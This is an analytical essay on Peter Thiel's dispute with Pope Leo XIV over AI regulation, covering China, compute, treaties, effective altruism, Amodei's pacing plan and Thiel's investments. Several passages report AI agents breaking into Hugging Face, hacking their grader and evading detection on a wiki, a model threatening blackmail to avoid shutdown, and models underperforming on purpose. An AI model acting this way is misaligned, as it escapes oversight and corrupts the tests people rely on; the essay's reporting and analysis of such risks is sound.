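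Some of Leo's opponents thought the encyclical would have no effect. Politico Magazine's *Does JD Vance Have to Choose Between Pope Leo and Peter Thiel?* (2026) quotes one who called it a document about "European technocratic regulation" and predicted that America would forget it within 24 hours. He underestimated its effect, because Thiel was still complaining about it four months later. Critics can't consistently call the letter forgettable and also blame it for losing the race.

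In spring 2025, a year before Leo's encyclical, four in five Americans already told Gallup that they preferred AI safety rules to faster development. Thiel seems to accept that the opposition is largely domestic, since Constantin reports that in the same interview he blamed Americans, rather than Beijing, for the backlash against AI. In November, six months after the encyclical, Trump was still telling foreign leaders that the United States opposed robust regulation. If the new Congress passes a strong AI law, Leo may have contributed a little, but voters, resigning researchers and the news will have contributed much more.

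### Whether China holds back for reasons of its own

Thiel is almost certainly right that the Chinese Communist Party will not take instructions from Leo. The party is officially atheist, Catholics make up less than 1% of China's population, and the Vatican does not have full diplomatic relations with Beijing. The two sides have an agreement on appointing bishops, which they have renewed several times, but it gives the pope no say over technology.

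This doesn't establish that China will develop AI without restraint. A government can limit AI for its own reasons, even if it ignores papal encyclicals. In *Pope Leo XIV, Peter Thiel, and the Future of Humanity*, the theologian Bär restates Thiel's argument with the stronger claim it needs, that authoritarian states press on without restraint while democracies restrict themselves.

Thiel gave a good reason to doubt this in an August 2024 conversation with the podcaster Joe Rogan, transcribed in *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* (2024). Rogan said that China would develop AI as fast as it could and that America would have to do the same. Thiel answered that the Chinese Communist Party was "crazy-fanatical" about keeping control and might therefore restrict AI in ways that Silicon Valley would not. He gave the example of China's internet companies, which had helped the party watch the population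 but also gave people a way to organise, and the party pushed aside founders such as Jack Ma of Alibaba. Even if a technology had an 80% chance of increasing the party's control, he suggested, the party might find the remaining 20% too great a risk.

Thiel said that he didn't fully believe this and that it was very speculative. He said AI might also go wrong in China because the party overestimated its own power. But events since then have made his speculation look more plausible. Since 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment before offering many public chatbots, and it holds them responsible for what the chatbots say. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for global governance of AI at a conference in Shanghai (Faggioli, *Peter Thiel’s antichrists, Pope Leo, and the new arms race*, 2026). On 3 November, China's economic planning agency said that the country would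 speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (*China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*, 2026).

The same month, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). The essay warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

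A country that is behind in AI has an obvious reason to propose limits on it, so Xi's speech to a largely foreign audience is weak evidence that China sincerely wants them. Faggioli says that influential Catholic observers also disagree about China's sincerity. The Qiushi essay is somewhat better evidence, because the journal's main readers are party officials, and the party has little reason to frighten them for show. But an essay isn't a policy, and China has been promising a general AI law since 2023. China does have rules for chatbots, but they mainly protect the party's control over what people read and would do little to restrain a military laboratory.

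China is therefore not the unrestrained competitor that Thiel's argument requires, although nobody yet knows whether it would slow its most powerful systems. Thiel spoke before the November announcements, so he can't be blamed for missing them, but he did know the argument because he had made it himself.

### What the American lead is worth

In 2024 Thiel also told Rogan that China was possibly "not even in the running". If that were still true, American safety rules would do very little to help China.

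The research group Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia had about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. Both are among the largest AI data centres. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than its American competitor Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

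At that ratio the American site is about fourteen times as large as the Chinese one. If its owner reserved a tenth of the capacity for safety tests, the rest would still be almost thirteen times as large as the Chinese site. If the Chinese site doubled every year and the American one didn't grow, the Chinese site would need nearly four years to catch up. The growth rate is hypothetical, and comparing two sites doesn't show the ratio between the two countries' computing capacity. But a country with a lead of roughly this size in computing would easily keep it under a testing law.

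The lead in the models themselves is much smaller. The best Chinese models are only some months behind the best American ones, so Chinese developers get a good deal out of limited hardware. If America stopped all development for a year and China carried on, China could well catch up or move ahead, however many chips sat idle in Tennessee. (It might gain less than this suggests, since Chinese developers learn from American models and would have fewer new ones to learn from.)

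How much of its lead a country would lose through restraint therefore depends on the kind of restraint. A rule that delays each release by a few weeks uses up a small part of a lead of several months, and less if the developer can work on the next model in the meantime. A long halt by one country could use up the whole lead. Leo asked for both regulation and a slowdown in the technology. Thiel's objection to regulation is weak, but his objection to a slowdown is considerably stronger if Americans are the only ones who slow down.

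Thiel's objection is strongest on weapons. Hale says that the encyclical asks for binding limits "above all on the battlefield". Thiel told Rogan that armies would have to put AI on drones, because an enemy can jam the radio link to a human pilot. If one army alone gave up such drones, it might lose to an army that kept them, and a lead in data centres would not protect its soldiers from them.

But Thiel's own account of military competition also makes it harder to justify putting the race with China first. He said that competition with China made AI "even more dangerous" and that there didn't "seem to be a good endgame". Being ahead of China does not protect Americans from an AI system that an American company can't control, or from a terrorist who uses an American model to design a virus. Chinese dominance would also be a serious harm, because a government that far ahead could threaten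 its neighbours and sell its surveillance methods to other dictators. Someone who weighs these dangers might accept a small loss of speed for a large gain in safety, but not a large loss of speed for a small gain in safety. Thiel doesn't weigh them against each other in the published remarks.

### International rules and one country stopping

The ethicist Kirchschlaeger (2026), in *“AI” as a Challenge to Human Dignity*, says that the encyclical calls for global regulation with independent and effective oversight. Leo did not ask the United States to stop while China continued. Kirchschlaeger is not impartial, since he also says that two proposals from his own research have Leo's support, but his description agrees with Leo's other statements.

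Whether a rule binds both countries or only one matters a great deal in a race. If the United States and China each spend three months testing every new model, neither gains on the other and both have safer models. If only the United States does this, it falls three months further behind each time. A person can therefore consistently support the joint rule and oppose the one-sided rule, and can also say that his own country should follow the rule only while the other does.

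Thiel thinks the distinction is empty for two reasons. One is that the effect of an appeal depends on who responds. If Leo addresses the whole world and only Americans respond, America slows down alone, whatever the encyclical asked for. This is a fair warning to American legislators, who might think they were answering a global appeal when they were acting by themselves. It is a weaker criticism of Leo, because nobody can negotiate a joint rule without first proposing it to both sides.

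The other reason is that Thiel wouldn't want the rules even if China accepted them. He told Rogan that global governance of computing power sounded "even worse" than the frightening AI scenario it was supposed to prevent, and he has long feared that such schemes lead to a one-world government. His complaint about China therefore looks secondary, because he objects that the rules help China if it refuses them and that they bind everyone if it agrees. Both objections could be correct, but no concession from Beijing would satisfy him, so settling whether China will listen wouldn't resolve his disagreement with the pope.

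Thiel used nuclear power to explain the dilemma to Rogan. Because reactors can help a country build bombs, he said, either a few countries keep the technology and deny it to the rest, which he called an "extreme double standard", or a world government regulates it for everybody. He thought neither sounded good. For weapons, though, most of the world accepted the double standard without a world government. The non-proliferation treaty recognises five nuclear powers and forbids the bomb to its other members. Countries without the bomb regularly complain that this is unfair.

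Enemies have also limited their weapons by direct agreement. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. They eliminated nearly 2,700 and let each other's inspectors watch. The United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating. An AI treaty would be harder to verify than one on missiles, which inspectors can count. Inspectors could find the largest data centres fairly easily, but it would be much harder to tell what the machines inside were doing, because the same chips can run a hospital's software or train a weapon.

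### Replies to Thiel

Constantin reports that the Vatican did not respond to Politico or Business Insider about the Berlin interview. It also did not answer questions about Aspen, according to CNN Chile. The Vatican continued its own work on AI, including a new association called AI4Peace.

Massimo Faggioli, a church historian at Villanova University, told the National Catholic Reporter that Thiel had a Cold War mentality in which "whoever is not working with us is working for the enemy". Thiel does not defend this assumption. A pope leads Catholics in both the United States and China and has no duty to help either country win. He may care whether their competition kills people, and trying to stop it does not put him on the side of whichever country is losing.

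In his own essay, Faggioli compares Leo with John XXIII, who published *Pacem in Terris*, his encyclical on peace, in 1963, a few months after the Cuban missile crisis. The encyclical dismayed many Western leaders because the pope was declining to give their side of the Cold War his religious backing. The crisis partly answers Thiel's point about communists and popes. When John appealed for peace by radio in October 1962, the Soviet party newspaper Pravda put his words on its front page. The appeal was useful to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, because he needed a dignified way to step back, not because he had become obedient to Rome. If Chinese leaders ever want a limit on AI for their own reasons, they may find it easier to accept a proposal that doesn't come from Washington.

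David Gibson of Fordham University was harsher, saying the remark showed Thiel's resentment of people who try to "set any limits on what Peter Thiel wants". Gibson may be right, but he explains Thiel's motive without answering his argument. Thiel's own attack on Leo in Nashville had the same weakness. Gibson added that the Chinese were ahead in "the race to anything-goes-AI". If he meant that China has fewer rules, he accepted the premise that Thiel's argument most depends on, and China's regulations suggest that both men are wrong.

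Daniel Rober, who chairs Catholic studies at Sacred Heart University in Connecticut, thought Thiel meant "more to provoke than engage". The laughter in Aspen fits that description. But Thiel repeated the argument in a long interview three months later, so it wasn't only a joke.

### Dupe or opportunist

Thiel could consistently believe that Leo is both China's dupe and the opportunist he described in Nashville. His claim about China concerns only the encyclical's effect, and an appeal for AI rules would slow American companies just as much whether it was cynical or sincere.

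The two accusations still weaken each other. If Leo chose AI because Americans already disliked it, American AI would face much the same pressure without him, and he has helped China very little. If he has really helped China, he must have persuaded Americans who would otherwise have left AI alone, which would mean he is leading opinion rather than following it. Thiel could answer that a famous opportunist can turn a vague dislike into an organised demand for laws. That does happen in politics, but Thiel would have to point to legislators or voters whom Leo persuaded, and so far he hasn't named any.

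## The charge against effective altruism and the AI developers who want to slow down

Tuddenham reported Thiel's claim that effective altruism has "brainwashed" a significant portion of the people working on AI. The claim implies they are sincere but wrong. It is still relevant to his accusation of opportunism, because many of the people who warn about AI also build it. They have no obvious reason to make their own product less popular, so Thiel needs to explain why they warn about it.

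### The philanthropist as Antichrist

Thiel has said that the Antichrist "probably presents as a great humanitarian" and "an extremely great philanthropist", giving an effective altruist as an example. He reasons that the Antichrist takes Christ's place by imitating him, and so would have to offer what Christianity promises, including relief for the poor and peace between enemies. An openly cruel tyrant would deceive nobody. Effective altruists fit this description better than most donors because they try to help strangers anywhere in the world, many of them count people not yet born, and they compare dangers by the number of lives at stake. People who think this way often work on threats to the whole world, and Thiel believes that such threats lead people to accept a world government.

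Thiel offers no way to tell real philanthropists from false ones, but he has acted on his suspicion. Reuters reported in October 2025, from recordings of the San Francisco lectures, that he had urged Elon Musk to back out of the Giving Pledge, a promise by very rich people to give away most of their money. By contrast, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in an essay quoted by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that wealthy people have an obligation to help with the dangers of AI. He added that it saddened him that many of them, especially in technology, now dismiss philanthropy as fraudulent or useless.

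Thiel once supported Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom he now counts among the "legionnaires of the Antichrist". He gave more than $1 million to Yudkowsky's research institute when few donors cared about AI risk, and in 2013 he spoke at an effective altruism conference. In 2025 he told his San Francisco audience that the Antichrist would come to power by "talking about Armageddon non-stop", Reason reported. Yudkowsky often warns of human extinction. His 2025 book with Nate Soares is called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they want an international treaty to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than people. In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in Time magazine that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

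Thiel can reasonably criticize Yudkowsky's proposed ban, because countries would need a lot of power to enforce it with bombs. But Yudkowsky proposes a treaty between existing states, not a world government, and most effective altruists who work on AI ask for much less than he does.

### Effective altruism inside the AI companies

Effective altruism took shape in Oxford around 2010, when the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill encouraged people to give a tenth or more of their income to charities with proven results, such as those that distribute malaria nets. The movement's interest in AI grew after Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014.

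The movement's donors soon began funding the laboratories. Open Philanthropy, which mainly gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, promised OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its head joined OpenAI's board. Amodei, who worked at OpenAI at the time, had advised Open Philanthropy on AI. He and several colleagues left to found Anthropic in 2021, with early money from Moskovitz and from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who also funds AI safety research. Sam Bankman-Fried, then the movement's best-known donor, led a larger investment in Anthropic in 2022, the year before a jury convicted him of fraud.

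Thiel is therefore right that effective altruists have had unusual influence on the industry, but that influence has limits. When OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, two of the four directors responsible had ties to the movement. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. The directors had complained about his candour, so the employees weren't simply voting on safety, but they hardly seem to have been brainwashed. Anthropic's leaders now keep their distance from the movement too, although this is a little awkward because some of their early backers had ties to it.

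Brainwashing would mean that people hold a belief because of pressure from those around them, whatever the reasons for it. This is possible in a small community whose members share funders, conferences and sometimes houses. But if such pressure were the main cause of concern about AI, that concern should be rare outside the community. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development. They included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Thinking Machines, Jakub Pachocki and John Schulman. Another signatory, Laura Weidinger, compared AI to electricity and asked for more care in how people introduce it, a much milder position than predicting extinction. The signatories are a minority of the workforce, and their signatures don't show where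 their beliefs came from, but Thiel's word "brainwashed" is unlikely to describe all of them.

Effective altruists also have an answer to the charge that they want stagnation. In 2013 Bostrom, whom Thiel also calls a legionnaire, listed four kinds of existential catastrophe, including permanent stagnation as well as extinction. Open Philanthropy started a $120 million fund in 2025 to speed up economic growth and scientific progress. People can want faster housing construction and medical research and still want AI companies to slow down, if they think AI is more dangerous.

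They can answer from the Bible as well. The prophet Jeremiah condemned leaders who said "peace, peace" when there was no peace. AI safety researchers are warning of a disaster, while Thiel is telling people not to let the warning frighten them into new laws.

Much of this quarrel depends on how powerful AI will be. In his 2025 interview with the New York Times, Thiel called AI "more than a nothing burger" but less than a total transformation of society, and compared it to the internet in the late 1990s. If he is right, people who fear extinction from AI have probably persuaded one another of an exaggerated danger. Their fear is much easier to understand if AI can soon do most scientific research by itself, including research on better AI. Thiel's modest estimate also weakens his case against regulation, since he said he wasn't sure AI was enough to end the stagnation. Rules that slow such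 a technology would do less harm than rules that slow the only way out of stagnation.

### What Amodei proposed

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) on 12 September, about two weeks before the first Nashville lecture. He had already called for more than transparency rules in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. In the September essay, he wanted companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up, though he did not ask them to stop training models.

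Amodei gave two reasons. AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building the next AI systems, a process called recursive self-improvement, and he thought progress had become drastically faster since about the summer. He was also alarmed by an incident OpenAI disclosed in July, in which a group of its AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. According to Amodei, the agents attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Nobody was hurt, but he worried that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

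His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each leading AI company gives a permanent team of outside evaluators roughly the access that its employees have. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance unchecked. They would need government help, partly because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
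3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying them.

The third step comes closest to what Thiel fears. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei thought the easiest agreement at this step would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. It would be harder to get rival countries to test models before release, possibly through a global standards body, and harder still to set a speed limit on AI that improves itself. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country its deterrent, which is far short of one-world government. Chinese cooperation is also far from certain. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China called the American companies'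 campaign a "Cold War tactic", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the idea serves Beijing.

In 2023, when Musk and many researchers called for a pause, Amodei thought it made little sense because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. Models were then too weak to show the faults that now worry him, and he compared studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. He thinks an extra year or two could now be used to reduce the danger greatly, because today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study.

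*Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call to slow* (Gupta, 2026) reports that Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks. He called outside evaluators a "great idea", promised that OpenAI would have them too, and welcomed federal safety standards. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, backed the general call to slow down. ABC News attributes a specific promise only to Altman.

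In November Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, admit outside evaluators, obey a speed limit on self-improving AI, and pace their progress generally. He still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks people can build it safely. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, complained in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it.

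### Fear, publicity or a way to hamper competitors

Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of hype and of trying to bend regulation to its own advantage. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) makes both accusations, calling existential risk the company's marketing department. A warning that a product might take over the internet does make the product sound powerful, which appeals to investors, and Anthropic was about to sell shares.

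Publicity may affect how loudly Anthropic warns about AI today, but it can't explain why Amodei started. In 2016, when he worked at Google and had no company to promote, he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Christopher Olah, who later presented the pope's encyclical, and others. *Concrete Problems* discusses fairly simple machines, such as a cleaning robot that gets a reward when it sees no mess and therefore switches off its own camera. The agents in the Hugging Face incident behaved somewhat like this when they attacked the program that graded them.

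The suspicion that AI developers want a slowdown to hold back competitors is stronger. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants regulation but warns against letting Anthropic and OpenAI design it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its head proposed slowing it down. If all developers agree to slow down, the leader becomes harder to overtake. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would not require developers to sacrifice "commercial advantage", and he wants to keep American export controls, which make it harder for Chinese companies to get advanced chips.

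However, self-interest can explain almost any position in this debate. Anthropic might want a slowdown because it is ahead, and Musk might want one because his company needs time to catch up. In 2023 he signed the call for a six-month pause and launched an AI company within months. His support is therefore weak evidence that he fears AI, although he was warning about it long before he launched the company. Amodei's rules would apply to the few companies that build the most advanced models, including his own, whereas a company that mainly wanted to keep out start-ups would ask for a licence that every small developer had to buy.

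Actions that require sacrifice are better evidence of sincerity than essays. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf observes that Amodei was very concerned, but not enough to delay Anthropic's stock offering. The company filed for it on 26 October, six weeks after the essay. OpenAI said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, though a company can have many reasons to postpone selling shares.

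Anthropic did keep its promise about evaluators. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had received employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. This exposes the company to embarrassment, which is some evidence that it is sincere. Karpf objects mainly to the design. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, and Karpf answers that bankers listen to those supervisors because the government can punish them. METR can publish a damning report but can't fine anyone. Amodei now wants a law that would require evaluators, so the two men disagree less on this point than they appear to.

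Amodei is probably sincere, given how long he has worked on the problem, and he also has a great deal of money at stake. His convictions and his financial interest can both influence what he proposes, so legislators should check his proposals as carefully as any other executive's.

### What specialists say about the danger

Some of the starkest warnings have come from employees who criticised their own companies. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training large models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September. He wrote in his resignation post that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend), publicly agreed and put the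 chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%. Hubinger also considers current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). His estimate is a personal judgment about what later systems might do, since no one has a formula for calculating that risk.

Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton spoke at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November, after Thiel's series ended. Christiano helped invent the method of training AI from human feedback. He saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He worries that models rewarded for high scores learn to game the grading instead of helping people. Hinton, whose work on neural networks won a Nobel Prize, said that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knows how to control it.

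In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026), Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, urged employees who care about safety to quit. Amodei would reject this advice because he believes that a careful company at the front can lead the others to adopt better practices.

Thiel could cite Christiano as an example of effective altruism's influence, since Christiano has been close to the movement for more than a decade. Hinton's and Bengio's views are harder to explain that way. Both had spent most of their careers making AI work, and became publicly alarmed in 2023, when language models improved faster than they had expected. Hinton left Google that year so he could speak freely. Donors close to effective altruism have since supported Bengio's safety organisation, but he was already worried by then.

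Tests and incidents have given researchers concrete reasons for concern. Axios recounts a test, disclosed by Anthropic, in which a Claude model threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair to avoid being shut down. *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (Meinke et al., 2024) reports that some models deliberately got arithmetic questions wrong after reading that a high score would lead developers to remove some of their abilities. Outside the laboratory, OpenAI's agents took over a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits and used it to swap tips for evading restrictions and detection, according to Nolan.

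Researchers designed both tests to encourage this behavior, so the results don't show how often it occurs in ordinary use. But developers rely on tests to decide whether a model is safe to release, and a reassuring result is harder to trust if a model can do badly on purpose.

Other specialists think the danger is exaggerated. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, told the Wall Street Journal in 2024 that talk of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S." He argued that language models could not really reason or plan. That argument has weakened now that agents can plan and carry out a break-in without being asked.

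Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a stronger case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that even capable inventions take decades to change society, because hospitals, courts and factories adopt new methods slowly, and that people can keep control with ordinary tools such as audits and limits on what a system may access. Like Thiel, they warn that drastic attempts to restrict AI would concentrate power, but they don't invoke the Antichrist. Their argument about slow adoption is weaker for AI research itself, which happens inside a few companies that adopt new tools almost at once.

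Surveys of specialists show both worry and optimism. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median rose to 10% when the question was reworded to mention people's inability to control AI. About two-thirds still thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Only about 15% of those invited took part, and worried researchers may have been more likely to respond.

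The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) surveyed 1,013 American AI experts and found that 56% expected AI to benefit the country over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of the public. The same share of experts worried more that government would regulate AI too little than too much. Many of these experts must therefore both like AI and want stricter rules for it. Thiel leaves out this combination when he portrays the profession as brainwashed.

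Specialists have generally expected slower progress than Christiano does. The researchers in Grace's survey collectively gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, if scientific work continued without major disruption. But in *AI wasn't overhyped* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored eighteen months of predictions and found that almost everyone had expected too little progress.

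### Warnings from before AI was unpopular

The idea that machines might escape human control is about as old as the computer. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that a machine might pursue the purpose people gave it instead of the one they meant, which is close to what Christiano worries about now. Irving John Good, who had broken codes with Turing during the war, described in 1965 how a machine that designed better machines could set off an "intelligence explosion". All three men raised these ideas before effective altruism existed and at a time when politicians could not win votes with them.

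In May 2023 Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Amodei and hundreds of others signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. American concern about AI jumped the same year, so the statement alone can't show whether the signers were leading public opinion or following it. But Amodei's paper on safety came out seven years earlier, and Turing gave his lecture seventy-two years earlier. People were therefore worried about AI long before Obama or Leo XIV could have gained anything from it, and those worried now include the chief scientist of OpenAI and researchers with no connection to the Democratic Party or the Catholic Church.

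## Thiel's own stake in AI rules and how the lectures were received

Thiel accused Obama and Leo XIV of having something to gain from what they say about AI. He also has a stake, part of which appears in public filings.

### Palantir

Thiel helped found Palantir in 2003 and chairs its board. According to Palantir's *Proxy Statement* (2026), his affiliates held about 58.1 million shares in April 2026. That is about 2.4% of the company. The count excludes shares under the three founders' joint voting agreement, so he may own more.

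He sold two million shares on 2 March for $289.7 million, or about $145 each, according to Paydirt's *Peter Thiel bought $122.3M of Palantir Technologies (PLTR)*, a page compiled from insiders' filings. At that price the 58.1 million shares were worth about $8.4 billion. That is probably at least a fifth of Thiel's fortune, which Motycka puts above $30 billion and Smiley at $40 billion.

The March sale is weak evidence of Thiel's view of regulation. Fortune (2026) had reported in February that he had a plan to sell up to two million shares by March 2027, and executives set up such plans in advance to guard against accusations of insider trading. Paydirt's headline purchase of 850,100 shares in November is doubtful because the same page puts his purchases over the past year at zero.

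The founders also have unusual control. Thiel, the chief executive Alexander Karp and Stephen Cohen hold a special class of shares that can bring their side's votes to just under half the total. At the annual meeting in June 2026, according to Boardroom Alpha, shareholders proposed an independent report on how Palantir vets military uses of its products, an assessment of its effect on human rights, and fuller disclosure of its political spending. The board recommended voting against the proposals, as boards usually do, and Thiel's own opinion isn't public. But the requests came from the company's owners, so someone who objects only to government control would have had no principled reason to resist them.

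AI rules would affect Palantir less than one might expect. The company mostly connects its customers' data to models that other companies build, so a law requiring developers to test advanced models would mainly affect its suppliers. Rules about how people use AI are a bigger threat. The European Union's AI Act bans predicting that someone will commit a crime based on profiling alone, and it requires measures such as record-keeping and human oversight for many other uses in policing and migration. But the Act exempts systems used only for defence or national security, which are a large part of Palantir's business.

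Regulation brings Palantir some of its customers, so Lichtenberg's claim that the company's business model depends on minimal oversight of surveillance technology is too simple. Banks buy Palantir's software for detecting money laundering because governments require them to watch their clients' transactions. Thiel therefore makes money from a small part of the financial surveillance he attacked in San Francisco.

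### Founders Fund

Thiel's other large interest is Founders Fund, the venture capital firm he co-founded in 2005. Outsiders know many of its investments, but because the firm is private, they rarely know the current size of a stake or how much of it belongs to Thiel.

Founders Fund's clearest interest in AI rules is Anduril, which makes drones and other weapons that can operate with little human control. Trae Stephens, a partner at Founders Fund, co-founded Anduril in 2017, and the fund invested $1 billion in it in June 2025, the fund's largest investment up to then. The ban on autonomous weapons that Pope Francis requested could outlaw some of Anduril's products, and Leo's call for limits on military AI threatens the same business. Stephens's wife, Michelle, co-founded ACTS 17, the Christian group that hosted the San Francisco lectures, Gazetteer SF reported.

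Founders Fund has also invested in the leading AI developers. It was an early backer of DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014. Thiel was among those who pledged money to OpenAI when it began in 2015, and his firm bought OpenAI shares in 2023. The firm first invested in SpaceX in 2008, and SpaceX merged with Elon Musk's AI company in February 2026. That same month, Founders Fund helped lead a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic.

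These holdings make Thiel's financial interest harder to determine. Big developers can afford the cost of testing rules much more easily than start-ups can. A coordinated slowdown might reduce the big developers' growth, or it might protect them from competitors, as critics of Anthropic suspect. Tuddenham points out that Thiel's hard line sets him apart from Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Musk, who all backed slowing down. Thiel's firm has invested in all three men's companies. If he cared only about those investments, he could have agreed with the people running the companies.

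He also expects AI to change society only modestly, and his hedge fund sold its entire holding in the chipmaker Nvidia in 2025. His opposition to a slowdown therefore probably reflects what he believes rather than an effort to promote AI shares. It is harder to tell whether belief or financial interest drives his opposition to limits on weapons and surveillance, because both his principles and his investments give him reason to oppose them.

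### Vance, Trump and political money

Thiel was the only major technology leader to endorse Donald Trump in 2016, according to Talking Points Memo's *A Spooky Halloween With Peter Thiel and the Antichrist*. He spent $1.25 million supporting Trump that year and then joined the presidential transition team.

JD Vance worked at Mithril Capital, one of Thiel's investment firms, in 2016 and 2017. Thiel later invested in Vance's own venture firm, and in early 2021 he took Vance to meet Trump, whom Vance had once criticised harshly. Thiel gave $15 million to support Vance's Senate campaign when, as Lichtenberg recalls, Vance was a long shot. Trump endorsed Vance shortly before the 2022 primary, and Vance won.

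Thiel has other connections to the administration. Michael Kratsios, whom Trump chose to direct the White House science office in his second term, used to be Thiel's chief of staff. In August 2025 the US Army made an agreement that lets it buy up to $10 billion of Palantir's software and services over ten years. Palantir also had large military contracts under Joe Biden, so the agreement doesn't prove favouritism. But as Palantir's chairman, Thiel has a good commercial reason not to quarrel with Trump. That may be why his published attacks in Nashville spared Trump, though party loyalty would explain it just as well.

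Vance's views on AI rules are close to Thiel's. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. Many Republicans who never worked for Thiel say the same, so Thiel may have influenced Vance or backed a man who already agreed with him.

There is less evidence that Thiel has paid for campaigns about AI. Leading the Future, the industry's largest campaign group, did not name him among its backers when it launched in 2025, although it did name his friend and defender Joe Lonsdale. His best-known recent political gift was $3 million at the end of December 2025 to a business group fighting a proposed tax on California's billionaires. Earlier that year he also gave about $850,000 to House Republicans. That could help a party that mostly opposes strict AI rules, but it was hardly a gift about AI. American law lets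 some political nonprofits keep their donors secret, so he may have spent more than the records show.

### The resemblance to his regulators

Critics have often observed that Thiel's Antichrist looks like the people who want to regulate his companies. Lichtenberg, who makes this case most fully, lists the AI Act, the Paris climate agreement, demands that Palantir explain its surveillance algorithms, and outside audits of OpenAI. He notes that Thiel opposed such things on political and economic grounds for decades before giving them a religious meaning. VisuNews found the same pattern in the Nashville lectures, where Thiel presented trends that were bad for his portfolio as signs of the Antichrist. Thiel implied that his interests and those of the West were the same, though he never said that his enemies were evil because they opposed him.

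*The Algorithm and the Antichrist*, an academic article in e-flux, argues that Thiel uses Carl Schmitt's idea of the katechon to portray public and international institutions as obstacles to American capitalism. It also argues that he talks more about the Antichrist than the katechon because a Greek word like that could never become popular in American politics.

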